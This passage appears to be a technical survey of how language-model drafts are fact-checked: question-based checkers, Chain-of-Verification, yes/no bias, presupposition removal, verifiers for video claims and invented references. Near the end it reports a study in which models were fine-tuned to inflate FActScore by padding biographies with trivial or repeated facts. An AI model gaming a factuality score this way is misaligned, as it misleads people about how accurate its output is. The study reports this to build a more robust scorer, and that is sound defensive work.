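where $A(q_i,D)$ is the answer found in the article and "sim" measures how similar two answers are. QAGS uses the answer found in the summary in place of $a_i$.

QAGS worked well by the standards of 2020. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, its scores correlated at 0.55 with human judgments, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap measure. The correlation rose from about 0.41 with five or ten questions to 0.58 with fifty.

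Wang and colleagues also read 400 questions and their answers from a second set of more loosely worded summaries. Only 8.75% of the questions were nonsense, but 32.5% of the answers taken from the article were wrong. In another 8% of cases, the answers from the article and the summary were both right but worded too differently for the program to match them. For example, "Where were the birds found?" got "six separate catacombs" from one text and "ancient Egypt" from the other.

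Another 8.25% of the questions were well formed but had no answer in the article, usually because the question repeated something the summary had invented. A checker needs to recognize such questions, so *QuestEval* (2021) lets its answering model return "unanswerable". In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that the question writer and the detection of unanswerable questions were especially important, and improved on earlier question-based checkers by an average of 14%.

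### Questions that copy the draft's errors

If the source article doesn't answer a question generated from a summary, something is wrong with the summary, but the checker can mark the wrong words as the error. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) gives the example of someone who collects matchbox labels. The article supports the collecting, but the summary adds "for the past 15 years". To test "matchbox labels", a program generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't mention anything collected for 15 years, so the checker finds no answer and marks the correct phrase "matchbox labels" as an error.

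Verification questions often copied errors from the summaries. On one set of single-sentence news summaries that contained errors, 93% of QAFactEval's questions repeated a detail that wasn't in the article, compared with 45% of QuestEval's shorter questions. Copied errors also led to wrong verdicts. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval correctly passed 93% of true phrases when the question contained no copied errors, but only 65% when it repeated an invented detail.

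Both checkers judged whole summaries reasonably well, which hid the problem. A question can inherit an error only from a summary that contains one, so even when that error leads a checker to flag the wrong words, the summary as a whole is still correctly judged faulty. But Kamoi and colleagues got better results at finding the faulty words on all three test sets with a trivial rule that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun missing from the article.

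Shorter questions copy less of the claim but can be too vague. In another example, a summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" copies nothing doubtful, but the article also reports rain elsewhere, so the answer could be "Norfolk and Lincolnshire". The checker would then reject the correct claim about Cambridgeshire.

To test whether better question writers could solve this, Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries. Short, medium and long questions all did about as well as the automatic ones. Choosing the best question for each phrase with hindsight improved the results significantly, so good questions existed, but picking them required already knowing where the errors were.

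Kamoi and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer entailment, in which a model judges the statement directly. The argument is strong for checkers that take a short phrase as the answer. But a modern language model can reply in a full sentence, such as "You collect matchbox labels, but the article doesn't mention for how long", and a comparison step that reads the whole reply could trace the error to the right words. Checking the identifying details first and using only confirmed ones in later questions would also help.

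Hiding names and noun phrases also leaves some errors with no question that targets them. About 26% of the false words in these summaries were outside such phrases. Suppose a draft says that an athlete named Lind "withdrew from" a race she won. Hiding her name gives the question "Who withdrew from the race?", which repeats the wrong verb.

### Choosing which claims to ask about

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and asking about all of them takes a lot of time and computation. One shortcut is to ask only about claims where the model's confidence seems low. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) select possible errors using the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next word or part of a word. A validation procedure then checks the selected items while the model is still writing, so the program can fix an error before later sentences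 build on it.

A low confidence score can just mean that the model had several good ways to continue. If "scientist" and "physicist" would both be correct, the probability is split between them. Confident errors are a more serious problem, because a program that questions only the least confident claims will miss them. For example, if a draft has 30 claims, six of them false, and only four of the false ones are among the ten that the program questions, even perfect questions will leave two errors in the draft.

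*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) has a model answer the same question several times and measures how far the answers entail one another. If their consistency falls in a middle range, where it is a less reliable guide to whether the answer is right, the method brings in a second model for comparison. It limits the share of questions that get this second check to control the amount of computation. The method judges whole answers, but a planner could apply the same idea to single claims. It would miss an error that the model repeats every time, because consistent answers don't get the second check.

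Confidence also doesn't show whether a claim matters to the reader, or whether the draft is misleading in a way that no single claim reveals. ClaimDecomp, a collection of political claims that Hu and colleagues used as one of their test sets, addresses the second problem. To build it, Chen and colleagues took 1,200 complex claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and had annotators write yes/no questions for them. The annotators could see the fact-checkers' explanation of each verdict, so they knew which points had decided it.

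About two thirds of the questions were "literal", meaning a reader could write them from the claim alone. The rest were "implied" and needed outside knowledge. Chen and colleagues sorted these into four kinds.

| Kind | Share | What the claim says | Implied question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 38.8% | The stock market crashed when Obama was elected. | Did Obama cause the crash? |
| Context | 37.6% | With postal voting, thousands of people sign ballots "all over the place". | Is fraud more likely with postal ballots? |
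| Implicit meaning | 16.5% | Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before an order on electric vehicles. | Was this improper insider trading? |
| Statistical rigor | 7.1% | No other country has as many gun deaths as the United States. | Does it also have the highest rate? |

A decomposer that extracts only what a sentence states would miss all four. It could confirm every figure in the gun-death claim without comparing the countries by population.

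Chen and colleagues trained T5-3B, a small language model by current standards, to write the questions. From the claim alone, it recovered 74% of the literal questions and 18% of the implied ones. When it was also given the fact-checkers' explanation, it recovered 95% and 50%. A stronger model would surely do better, but reading some evidence before planning would still help, because evidence often reveals what is misleading about a claim.

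Even a few irrelevant questions can make verdict predictions much worse. In one test, Chen and colleagues predicted PolitiFact's six-level verdict from the share of questions answered "yes", with a macro-F1 of 0.30 on 50 claims. When one of the researchers removed unrelated questions, an average of only 0.3 per claim, the score rose to 0.46. The method still weighted all the remaining questions equally, which was unsuitable when one of them was decisive.

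In an earlier dataset, QABriefs, annotators wrote broader questions. One question, for a claim that a congressman took money from payday lenders and would let them exploit soldiers, was "What are Payday lenders?" The answer is useful background, but it would be the same if the accusation were false. Raters who compared the two datasets on 42 claims gave ClaimDecomp's questions 3.60 out of 5 for helpfulness and QABriefs' 2.88. ClaimDecomp's questions included "Has Barr received \$36,550 from payday lenders?", which passes the test of a good question but states the figure being checked.

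### Open and yes/no questions in Chain-of-Verification

Stating the figure makes the question precise, but it also suggests an answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether this matters when a model checks its own work. They gave Llama 65B 55 requests based on Wikipedia categories, such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films", and compared three kinds of verification question:

- A template: "Does X answer the question?", with each item on the list in place of X.
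- Yes/no questions that the model wrote itself.
- Open questions that the model wrote itself, which ask for the fact without stating it.

The table shows the precision of the final lists. Without any checking, it was 0.12.

| Questions | Answered jointly, with the draft in view | Answered separately |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions were better only when the model answered them separately. In the joint version, the draft was still in the prompt, so the model could copy its earlier answer. Removing the draft raised precision by three or four points for the first two kinds of question and by seven points for open questions.

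The difference between 0.22 and 0.19 is also small. The final lists produced with open questions averaged about two items each, or roughly 110 in all, so three percentage points amount to three or four items. Dhuliawala and colleagues don't report a significance test. The result favours open questions, but one experiment of this size on a 2023 model can't establish a general rule.

The item counts show how far a real check can be from the invented one at the start of this section. With separately answered open questions, correct items per list fell from 0.55 to 0.52 and wrong ones from 4.05 to 1.52. The revised lists therefore had about 95% as many correct items and 38% as many wrong ones. If revision only removed items, a correct item was about two and a half times as likely to survive as a wrong one. In the invented example, the open question was eight times as likely to confirm a true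 claim as a false one. (The counts imply a final precision of about 0.25, slightly above the published 0.22, so these ratios are approximate.)

Two conversations with GPT-3.5 show that a yes/no question can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it answers the open question correctly. Asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, it correctly answered July 29, 1957, but asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957, it answered yes. Asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, it answered Washington, D.C., but when the question suggested Boston, it agreed and then named the hospital in Washington. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

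Dhuliawala and colleagues report 70% accuracy for verification questions on the easier birthplace task. Any true birthplace counts as correct, so this figure doesn't measure how well the questions separate good list entries from bad ones. The shares of good and bad entries that survive revision are more useful for that.

### Do newer models still agree too easily?

Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tends to agree with a claim whether it is right or wrong. People also do this in surveys, and psychologists call it acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the opposite tendency in English.

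The test used legal texts and required one-word answers. A neutral question offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void" for "What kind of clause is this?" The yes/no version was "Is this clause valid?" If models tended to agree, they would say "yes" more often than they had chosen "Valid". In English, all five models said "yes" less often. GPT-4o chose the first option for 2,129 of 3,394 questions but said "yes" to only 1,249 when the question stated that option.

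Braun also asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" and concluded that the models favoured the word "no" regardless of what it meant, but the published counts look more like the result of a tendency to disagree. A consistent model would say "no" to this question whenever it had chosen "Valid" in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose "Valid" 2,129 times but said "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. In every English version of the question, all five models rejected the stated option more often than in the neutral version.

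Part of the shift could also come from the order of the options. The neutral questions always listed the same option first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would choose it too often there and seem to reject it more in the yes/no version. The wording also changed the answers in German and Polish, but without a clear pattern.

Changing GPT-4o's English questions to yes/no form increased its correct rejections of claims by 48% and its wrong rejections by 29%. A program that checked drafts with yes/no questions would therefore catch more errors but also delete more true claims.

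So the 2023 observation doesn't describe language models in general. Braun's experiment doesn't settle whether open questions still work better for self-checking. The legal text was in the prompt, so the models had to interpret it, whereas a model had to recall Kishida's birthday from memory. The "neutral" questions also offered two options, so they weren't open. No published study seems to have repeated the 2023 comparison on models released in 2026.

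Developers can measure this for their own model with fairly little effort. They can take a few hundred claims known to be true, make a false version of each by changing one detail, and count how often the model confirms each kind. The rates for the true and false versions are $t$ and $f$ in the formula above. A model that answers yes to 95% of the true versions and 5% of the false ones can safely use yes/no questions, regardless of the 2023 results for ChatGPT.

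### Removing what a question takes for granted

Open questions can also mislead, because many of them take part of the claim for granted. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example of a false claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. The question "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" presupposes that there were Oscars that year and that a Bollywood film won one, but the first ceremony was in 1929. A model that accepts the premise may answer with a film title.

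Their method has a language model write questions about a claim and then rewrite each one to remove its presuppositions. The Oscar question becomes three:

- Was there an Oscar in 1928?
- If there was, has any Bollywood film won it?
- If so, which one?

A reasoning model then receives the claim, the evidence and the questions, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The questions guide the model's reading, whereas Chain-of-Verification answers them separately and compares the answers with the draft. When Roy Dipta and Ferraro added a step that wrote out the answers first, accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, perhaps because mistakes in those answers led the model to misjudge the claim.

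The reported gains from the full method are two to five points, but most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. The table gives balanced accuracy for each dataset, averaged from the published results over two models and three verification prompts. BioNLI contains biomedical claims, and the 300-claim set is a sample from it.

| Dataset | No questions | Ordinary questions | Presuppositions removed |
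|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, full | 74.3% | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| BioNLI, 300 claims | 70.7% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| WiCE | 78.8% | 81.7% | 81.3% |

Removing presuppositions from verification questions raised accuracy on BioNLI in every comparison but one, where it made no difference. On WiCE, it lowered accuracy in four of six comparisons. Roy Dipta and Ferraro describe the benefit as consistent, which is true compared with using no questions but not compared with using ordinary questions.

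The effect of the questions also depended on the verification prompt. Of the three prompts, the one adapted from MiniCheck performed best without questions. With that prompt, ordinary questions made almost no difference on average, while removing presuppositions added about one point. With the other two prompts, ordinary questions added 3.5 points and removing presuppositions added half a point. Much of the overall gain therefore came from making up for weaker prompts, which is useful when there is no time to tune them.

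A language model checked the questions against WiCE's existing subclaims and judged that o4-mini's questions covered 89% of the subclaims and QwQ-32B's covered 87%. A subclaim also counted as covered if several questions together addressed it. Errors in the remaining 11% to 13% of subclaims would have to be found some other way.

The rewriting can also produce far too many questions. One medical claim went from five questions to 20, including "Does DM exist?", where DM is the disease in the claim. The list still included all five original questions with their presuppositions intact. The model overlooked some of the questions and reached the wrong verdict. In another example, the 12 questions were out of order, so "If yes, what is reflected in them?" no longer followed the question it depended on. A pipeline that sends each question in a separate prompt would also separate every "if so" question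 from the one it depends on, so it would need to write the condition out in full.

Removing presuppositions also tends to turn open questions into yes/no ones. "Was there an Oscar in 1928?" assumes less than the original question, but it states the doubtful year, which makes it easy to agree. An open question can sometimes avoid both the presupposition and the doubtful year. For example, the answer to "In what year were the first Oscars awarded?" is 1929, which rules out the claim. If there is no such question, the planner can ask the yes/no question first and request details only if the answer is yes.

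### Nine ways to question one answer

*Do I Really Know?* uses nine kinds of verification question in its training examples. It illustrates all of them with the same mistake, a model naming Toronto as the capital of Canada, which makes them easy to compare. The questions below are shortened.

| Design | Question | How it treats "Toronto" |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Which Canadian city is the official seat of the national government? | Leaves it out |
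| Category | Is Toronto a provincial capital, the federal capital or something else? | Names it but leaves its role open |
| Implication | If Toronto were the capital, where would you expect to find Parliament? | Supposes that it is the capital |
| Mutual exclusivity | If Toronto were the capital, which city would host Parliament? | Supposes that it is the capital |
| Comparison | If Toronto were the capital because of its size, would New York be the US capital? | Supposes that it is the capital |
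| Inverse | Toronto is the capital of which country? | States that it is the capital |
| Justification | Why do you say that Toronto is the capital? | Repeats the model's answer |
| Time and cause | When and why was Toronto chosen as the capital? | States that it was chosen |
| Authority | Where could one find an official source confirming that Toronto is the capital? | Assumes that a source exists |

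Only the first question leaves out the drafted answer. The category question names Toronto but still works well, because the correct reply, "provincial capital", contradicts the draft.

Answers to the implication question are harder to interpret. A model that believes Toronto is the capital will place Parliament there, but so may a model that knows the capital is Ottawa and follows the instruction to suppose otherwise. The answer is therefore weak evidence of what the model believes. The inverse question has a similar fault, since a model that goes along with the premise will answer "Canada" for Toronto, as it would for Ottawa. "What, if anything, is Toronto the capital of?" would be better, because the correct answer is Ontario.

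The questions about reasons, dates and sources expose the error very clearly, but only if the model rejects the false premise. Otherwise, it may invent a founding date or a government publication, giving the program a second false claim that seems to support the first.

The rephrasing prompt gives the question writer both the correct answer and the model's answer. To prevent hints, it instructs the writer not to assume that the model was right or include clues from the correct answer. Outside training, the correct answer isn't available, so the writer can give away only the drafted one. A planner could prevent this too by blanking out the drafted answer in the sentence it gives the writer, as the summary checkers do.

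Rephrasing a question can expose an answer that changes with the wording, but not an error that the model repeats however the question is phrased, such as naming Toronto as the capital of Canada. To catch that kind of error, the program needs evidence from outside the model.

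## Case reports and stress tests of checks that pass false claims

An invented detail can get past a checking pipeline at several points, and a well-worded question prevents this at only one of them. For example, a made-up sentence calls Charles Babbage a "French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic", though he never reviewed food. The table follows the words "food critic" through a hypothetical run of a pipeline.

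| Step | What happens to "food critic" | Why the error survives |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The decomposer leaves it out. | Nobody checks it. |
| Splitting | The decomposer changes it to "inventor". | The verifier confirms "inventor", but the draft still says "food critic". |
| Splitting | The decomposer shortens it to "critic". | Babbage published a book attacking the Royal Society, so he was a critic of a sort. |
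| Questioning | The planner asks "What did he write as a food critic?" | The model invents a title, which looks like confirmation. |
| Searching | No source mentions food criticism. | The verifier looks for a contradiction and finds none. |
| Combining | Someone has already corrected "French", so three of the four claims pass. | A majority rule accepts the sentence. |

Omission and vagueness have already occurred in real systems. VeriScore's prompt missed 44% of the verifiable content in Copilot's answers. Biographies that mix up people with the same name can get a perfect FActScore because the name alone could refer to any of them.

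### Claims that never reach the verifier

Some pipelines also limit the number of claims. HallDetect, the checker that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, extracts at most four claims per sentence and ten in total. That is enough for a short summary, but ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study averaged about 35 facts, so the same limit would omit about 25 of them unless the extractor combined several into one claim. If the extractor worked through the text in order, the missing facts would come from the end, where errors were most common.

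A decomposer can silently correct a false claim because it is usually a language model that has learned something about the subject. Given a sentence that calls Babbage French, it may write "English" because that word is more likely. To prevent this, Oukelmoun and colleagues' prompt tells the extractor to copy each claim as written, however implausible, without using outside knowledge or correcting anything. They don't report a run without this rule, so their results don't show how often a decomposer corrects claims or how much the rule helps.

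Copying word for word also makes it harder to write the standalone claims that the same prompt calls for. An exact copy of "She won a medal" leaves "she" unexplained. Oukelmoun and colleagues call unresolved pronouns the main bottleneck in their pipeline, because these pronouns lead to false contradictions. A simple program could enforce most of the copying rule by listing the words in each claim that don't appear in the draft. The list would include "English". It would also include any name the decomposer had added as context, and a person or a second prompt could then approve those names.

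### Why silent evidence is hard to judge

The two errors in the Babbage sentence take different evidence to catch. Any biography will describe him as English, which directly contradicts "French". But no biography says he wasn't a food critic, because nobody would think to write that. To reject that claim, a verifier has to notice that biographies don't mention him being one.

Min and colleagues sorted 30 facts from PerplexityAI's biographies that annotators had marked as unsupported. For 13 of them, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the fact, for example by giving a different year. Finding the error in another seven required reading the whole page. One biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye, but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. Most of the remaining ten were subjective statements or annotators' mistakes.

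An automatic verifier usually sees only a few passages, so it can't tell whether a fact is missing from the whole page or just from those passages. FActScore uses five passages of at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts ChatGPT reached with these passages. In 21 cases, the passages contained no direct evidence either way, and in five, irrelevant passages led to the error. Most of ChatGPT's errors were accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support, which is more harmful in a program that corrects drafts than rejecting supported facts.

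A verifier may also accept a claim because it sounds likely. Three versions of the FActScore verifier, including one that had retrieved passages, accepted the unsupported claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Min and colleagues attribute this error to an association between names and nationalities. A different method, which hides each word of a claim and uses Wikipedia text to estimate how well that word fits, rejected the claim because of a passage describing Oboh as Canadian.

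Citations in the draft didn't indicate whether a sentence was supported, either. In PerplexityAI's biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had a citation.

How much silence proves depends on whether the source would have mentioned the fact. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true before the search, and $m$ the chance that the source would mention it if it were true. If the source never supports a false claim, then after a search that finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true is

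$$\frac{p\,(1-m)}{p\,(1-m)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.7. A full-length biography of Babbage would almost certainly mention a career in food criticism, so $m$ might be 0.95, and the lack of any mention lowers the probability that the claim is true to about 10%. A Wikipedia page is much less likely to mention an actor's gifts to charity. If $m$ is 0.3, the probability falls only to 62%. One of the seven facts that took a whole page to reject was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, which may well be true.

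A planner can therefore make a missing mention more informative by choosing which source to check. A full cast list is better than a short biography for checking whether Faye was in *Cleopatra*, because a cast list is meant to be complete.

### Three verifiers for claims about a video

In August 2026, Kumar's *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* tested three verifier designs on 40 claims about *Big Buck Bunny*, a ten-minute animated film. A small vision model captioned one frame from every five seconds of the film. For each question, a language model drafted claims from the most relevant captions and gave each claim a timestamp. The verifier then checked each claim against the frame at its timestamp.

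Kumar wrote 12 questions. Five were about things in the film, and two asked what happens at the very beginning or end. The other five assumed something that isn't in the film, such as a car or a dragon, much as "What did he write as a food critic?" assumes that Babbage was a food critic. The drafting model mostly answered as if these false premises were true. When asked what color the car was, it said blue.

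| Verifier | Claims flagged, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The vision model sees the frame and the claim, and answers whether the image supports the claim. | 0 |
| The vision model captions the frame without seeing the claim, and a language model compares the two under a strict prompt. | 40 |
| The same, with a prompt that allows paraphrase. | 0 |
| The vision model captions the frame without seeing the claim, and a small entailment classifier compares the two. | 12 |

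Asking the vision model directly about a claim was useless. When it approved the claim about the blue car, its stated reason only repeated the claim. Hiding the claim from the vision model solved that problem, but the language model that compared claims with captions then rejected either every claim or none, depending on the prompt. Under the strict prompt, it rejected a claim about a squirrel because the caption said "squirrel character".

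The entailment classifier did much better. It flagged none of the 19 claims drafted for the ordinary questions and 11 of the 14 drafted for the false-premise questions. It labeled seven of those 11 "neutral" and only four "contradiction". Captions describe what is in a frame, so the caption of a frame without a car doesn't say that there is no car. If the program had acted only on contradictions, it would have missed the seven fabrications labeled "neutral".

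According to Kumar, the other three claims weren't fabrications. For example, when asked about a nonexistent human character, the drafting model replied that the character was peeking out from behind a rock, which was true of an animal in the frame. By this reading, the classifier caught every fabrication, although the paper reports a catch rate of 79%.

Rejecting neutral claims did no harm in this test, but the setup made that likely. The drafting model wrote its claims from captions, and the same vision model that wrote those captions later recaptioned the frames, so a true claim would often nearly repeat the new caption. An error in the first caption could also recur in the second and pass the check. A draft written from memory would contain many true details that the evidence doesn't mention, and rejecting every neutral claim would delete those too.

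The test was also very small, covering one film and 12 questions, and it reported no confidence intervals. One summary table gives the classifier's flag rate as 68%, which doesn't match the 12 of 40 in the detailed results. The models had only two and three billion parameters. Larger ones might do better on the direct question, since the larger models in Braun's test on legal texts tended to reject the stated option. Kumar doubts that size would change a trained classifier's advantage, but didn't test this.

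### A right answer about the wrong event

Six of the seven claims about the film's beginning and end passed. The search matched captions by meaning and ignored their position, so it could return a frame from the middle of the film. A claim could then describe that frame accurately and still be a wrong answer.

The Texas example from Dhuliawala and colleagues is a similar mistake in text, because it uses a question about the 1836 secession to check the date of the 1845 annexation. Texas declared independence from Mexico on March 2, 1836, and became a US state on December 29, 1845. *Texas enters the Union* (HISTORY.com editors, 2010) gives the same years.

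The question could also confirm a false date, besides flagging the true one. If the draft had dated the annexation to 1836, the answer would have matched it.

None of the comparison step's three labels fits an answer about a different event, so the step can't report the problem. A fourth label would let the pipeline discard the result and ask "When did the United States annex Texas?" instead. The example is an illustration of the method, not a logged failure, so it doesn't show how often such questions occur.

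### Questions about references that don't exist

The question "What did he write as a food critic?" is a bad check if the pipeline runs it once and accepts the answer. Running it several times in separate prompts can be useful, because a model that is making up the answer may give a different one each time.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on books and papers. They had six models each list five references on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if an exact-phrase web search found nothing. Four experts labeled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and Llama 2 13B, the worst of the six, 76.7%.

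Each model then checked its own titles in two ways:

- The direct question asks whether the reference exists. The model answers ten times, and the score is the share of answers that say yes.
- The indirect question asks who wrote it, in three separate sessions. The model then estimates how far the lists of authors overlap, and the average overlap is the score.

The indirect question presupposes that the reference exists, which would normally be a fault. But this pipeline only checks whether the answers agree and never counts an answer as confirmation.

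For GPT-4, both methods worked well and about equally, with an AUROC of 87.8 for the indirect question and 88.7 for the best of three direct ones. The indirect question did better for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Neither method was effective for the smallest models. Combining the two gave the best result for every model.

Some invented references still got consistent answers. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another invented title that began with "Exploratory Data Analysis", two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book of that name. The model seems to have supplied the most likely author for each title, so consistent answers didn't mean that it had recalled a real book.

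The same could happen with Babbage. Three separate answers might all name *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, a real book of his, and their agreement would look like evidence that he was a food critic. The pipeline would need another question about whether the book reviews any food.

### Errors that training can reinforce

Asking a model the same question again can catch its mistakes only if they vary between answers. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that training can make mistakes more stable. Models that reason before answering often learn through reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. If the reasoning contains a false fact but the answer is right, training makes the whole text more likely, including the false fact.

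Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on factual questions. They collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, and turned each into a multiple-choice question that offered it as an option. They compared how often the models chose the false statement before and after the training step that had rewarded it.

Afterward, the models chose the false statements more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For false statements taken from questions outside the training set, the change was 0.17 points. Retracting a false statement later in the same reasoning made a difference of at most 0.18 points. When one of the options was "None of the above", the models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it.

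This doesn't yet show that a model will repeat its own error when it answers an open verification question. The main effect is fairly small, and the multiple-choice test shows the model the false statement, much as a yes/no question does. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that choosing the statement there doesn't imply producing it freely. But they also found that the model became more likely to generate the false statement in response to the original question, which is closer to an open question. Removing the draft from the prompt only prevents copying, and doesn't remove an error the model has learned.

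### Scores that hide an invented detail

Even a correct list of claims can produce a misleading score. HallDetect subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, so a claim that the source doesn't address scores near zero. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with an invented summary of a city's transit plan, which adds that the new stations will have underground parking. They give this claim probabilities of 0.06 for entailment and 0.21 for contradiction, so it scores −0.15, which is low enough to flag the whole summary.

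The highest contradiction probability comes from a sentence about bus routes, which has nothing to do with parking. If that probability had been 0.04, the claim would have scored +0.02 and avoided the automatic flag. With six other claims at 0.90, the summary's geometric mean would then have been high enough to pass. Whether the checker catches the invented parking can therefore depend on a small difference between two low numbers, neither of which is much evidence about parking.

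Adding obvious facts to a draft can also raise its average score. Two of the four claims in the Babbage sentence are true. Adding six more true claims, such as "Babbage was a person" and "Babbage existed", would raise the score from 50% to 80% without removing either error.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to exploit this by writing biographies that stated obvious facts or repeated the same few facts in different words. They then scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without Core, their method for filtering claims before verification.

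| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's obvious statements scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, perhaps because it helps only if the model can produce at least one true fact about a person to repeat.

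In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported facts false, and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

Core works between the decomposer and the verifier. It first gives each claim $c$ a weight that measures how surprising the claim would be to someone who knew only trivial things about the subject. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of such trivial statements, for example that the subject is a person or breathes. The weight is

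$$w(c)=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left[-\log P(c\mid h)\right]$$

A claim that is nearly certain given one of these statements has a weight near zero, and Core excludes it if the statement entails it. From the remaining claims, Core selects the set with the greatest total weight. If $x_i$ is 1 for a selected claim and 0 otherwise, the problem is

$$\max\sum_i w_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i+x_j\le 1\ \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

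This prevents a draft from getting credit twice for the same information. Another condition requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from their source sentences. In the padded Babbage example, Core should remove the six trivial claims and return the score to two out of four.

The weights also stop a model from gaining credit by listing every possibility. "The coin landed heads and tails" could be split into two claims, one of which must be true, giving a score of 50%. But a coin can't land both ways, so the combined claim has a very low probability and a greater weight than its two parts together. Core therefore keeps the combined claim, and the score is zero.

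When several claims form a chain, Core keeps the most informative one, such as "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", and drops shorter versions without the year or the mission. If the long claim fails, the program has to go back to the shorter ones to find the part that needs correcting. Core's score also doesn't make a single invented detail stand out. If one of 30 informative claims is false, the score is still about 97%, so an editor needs the list of failed claims as well as the average.
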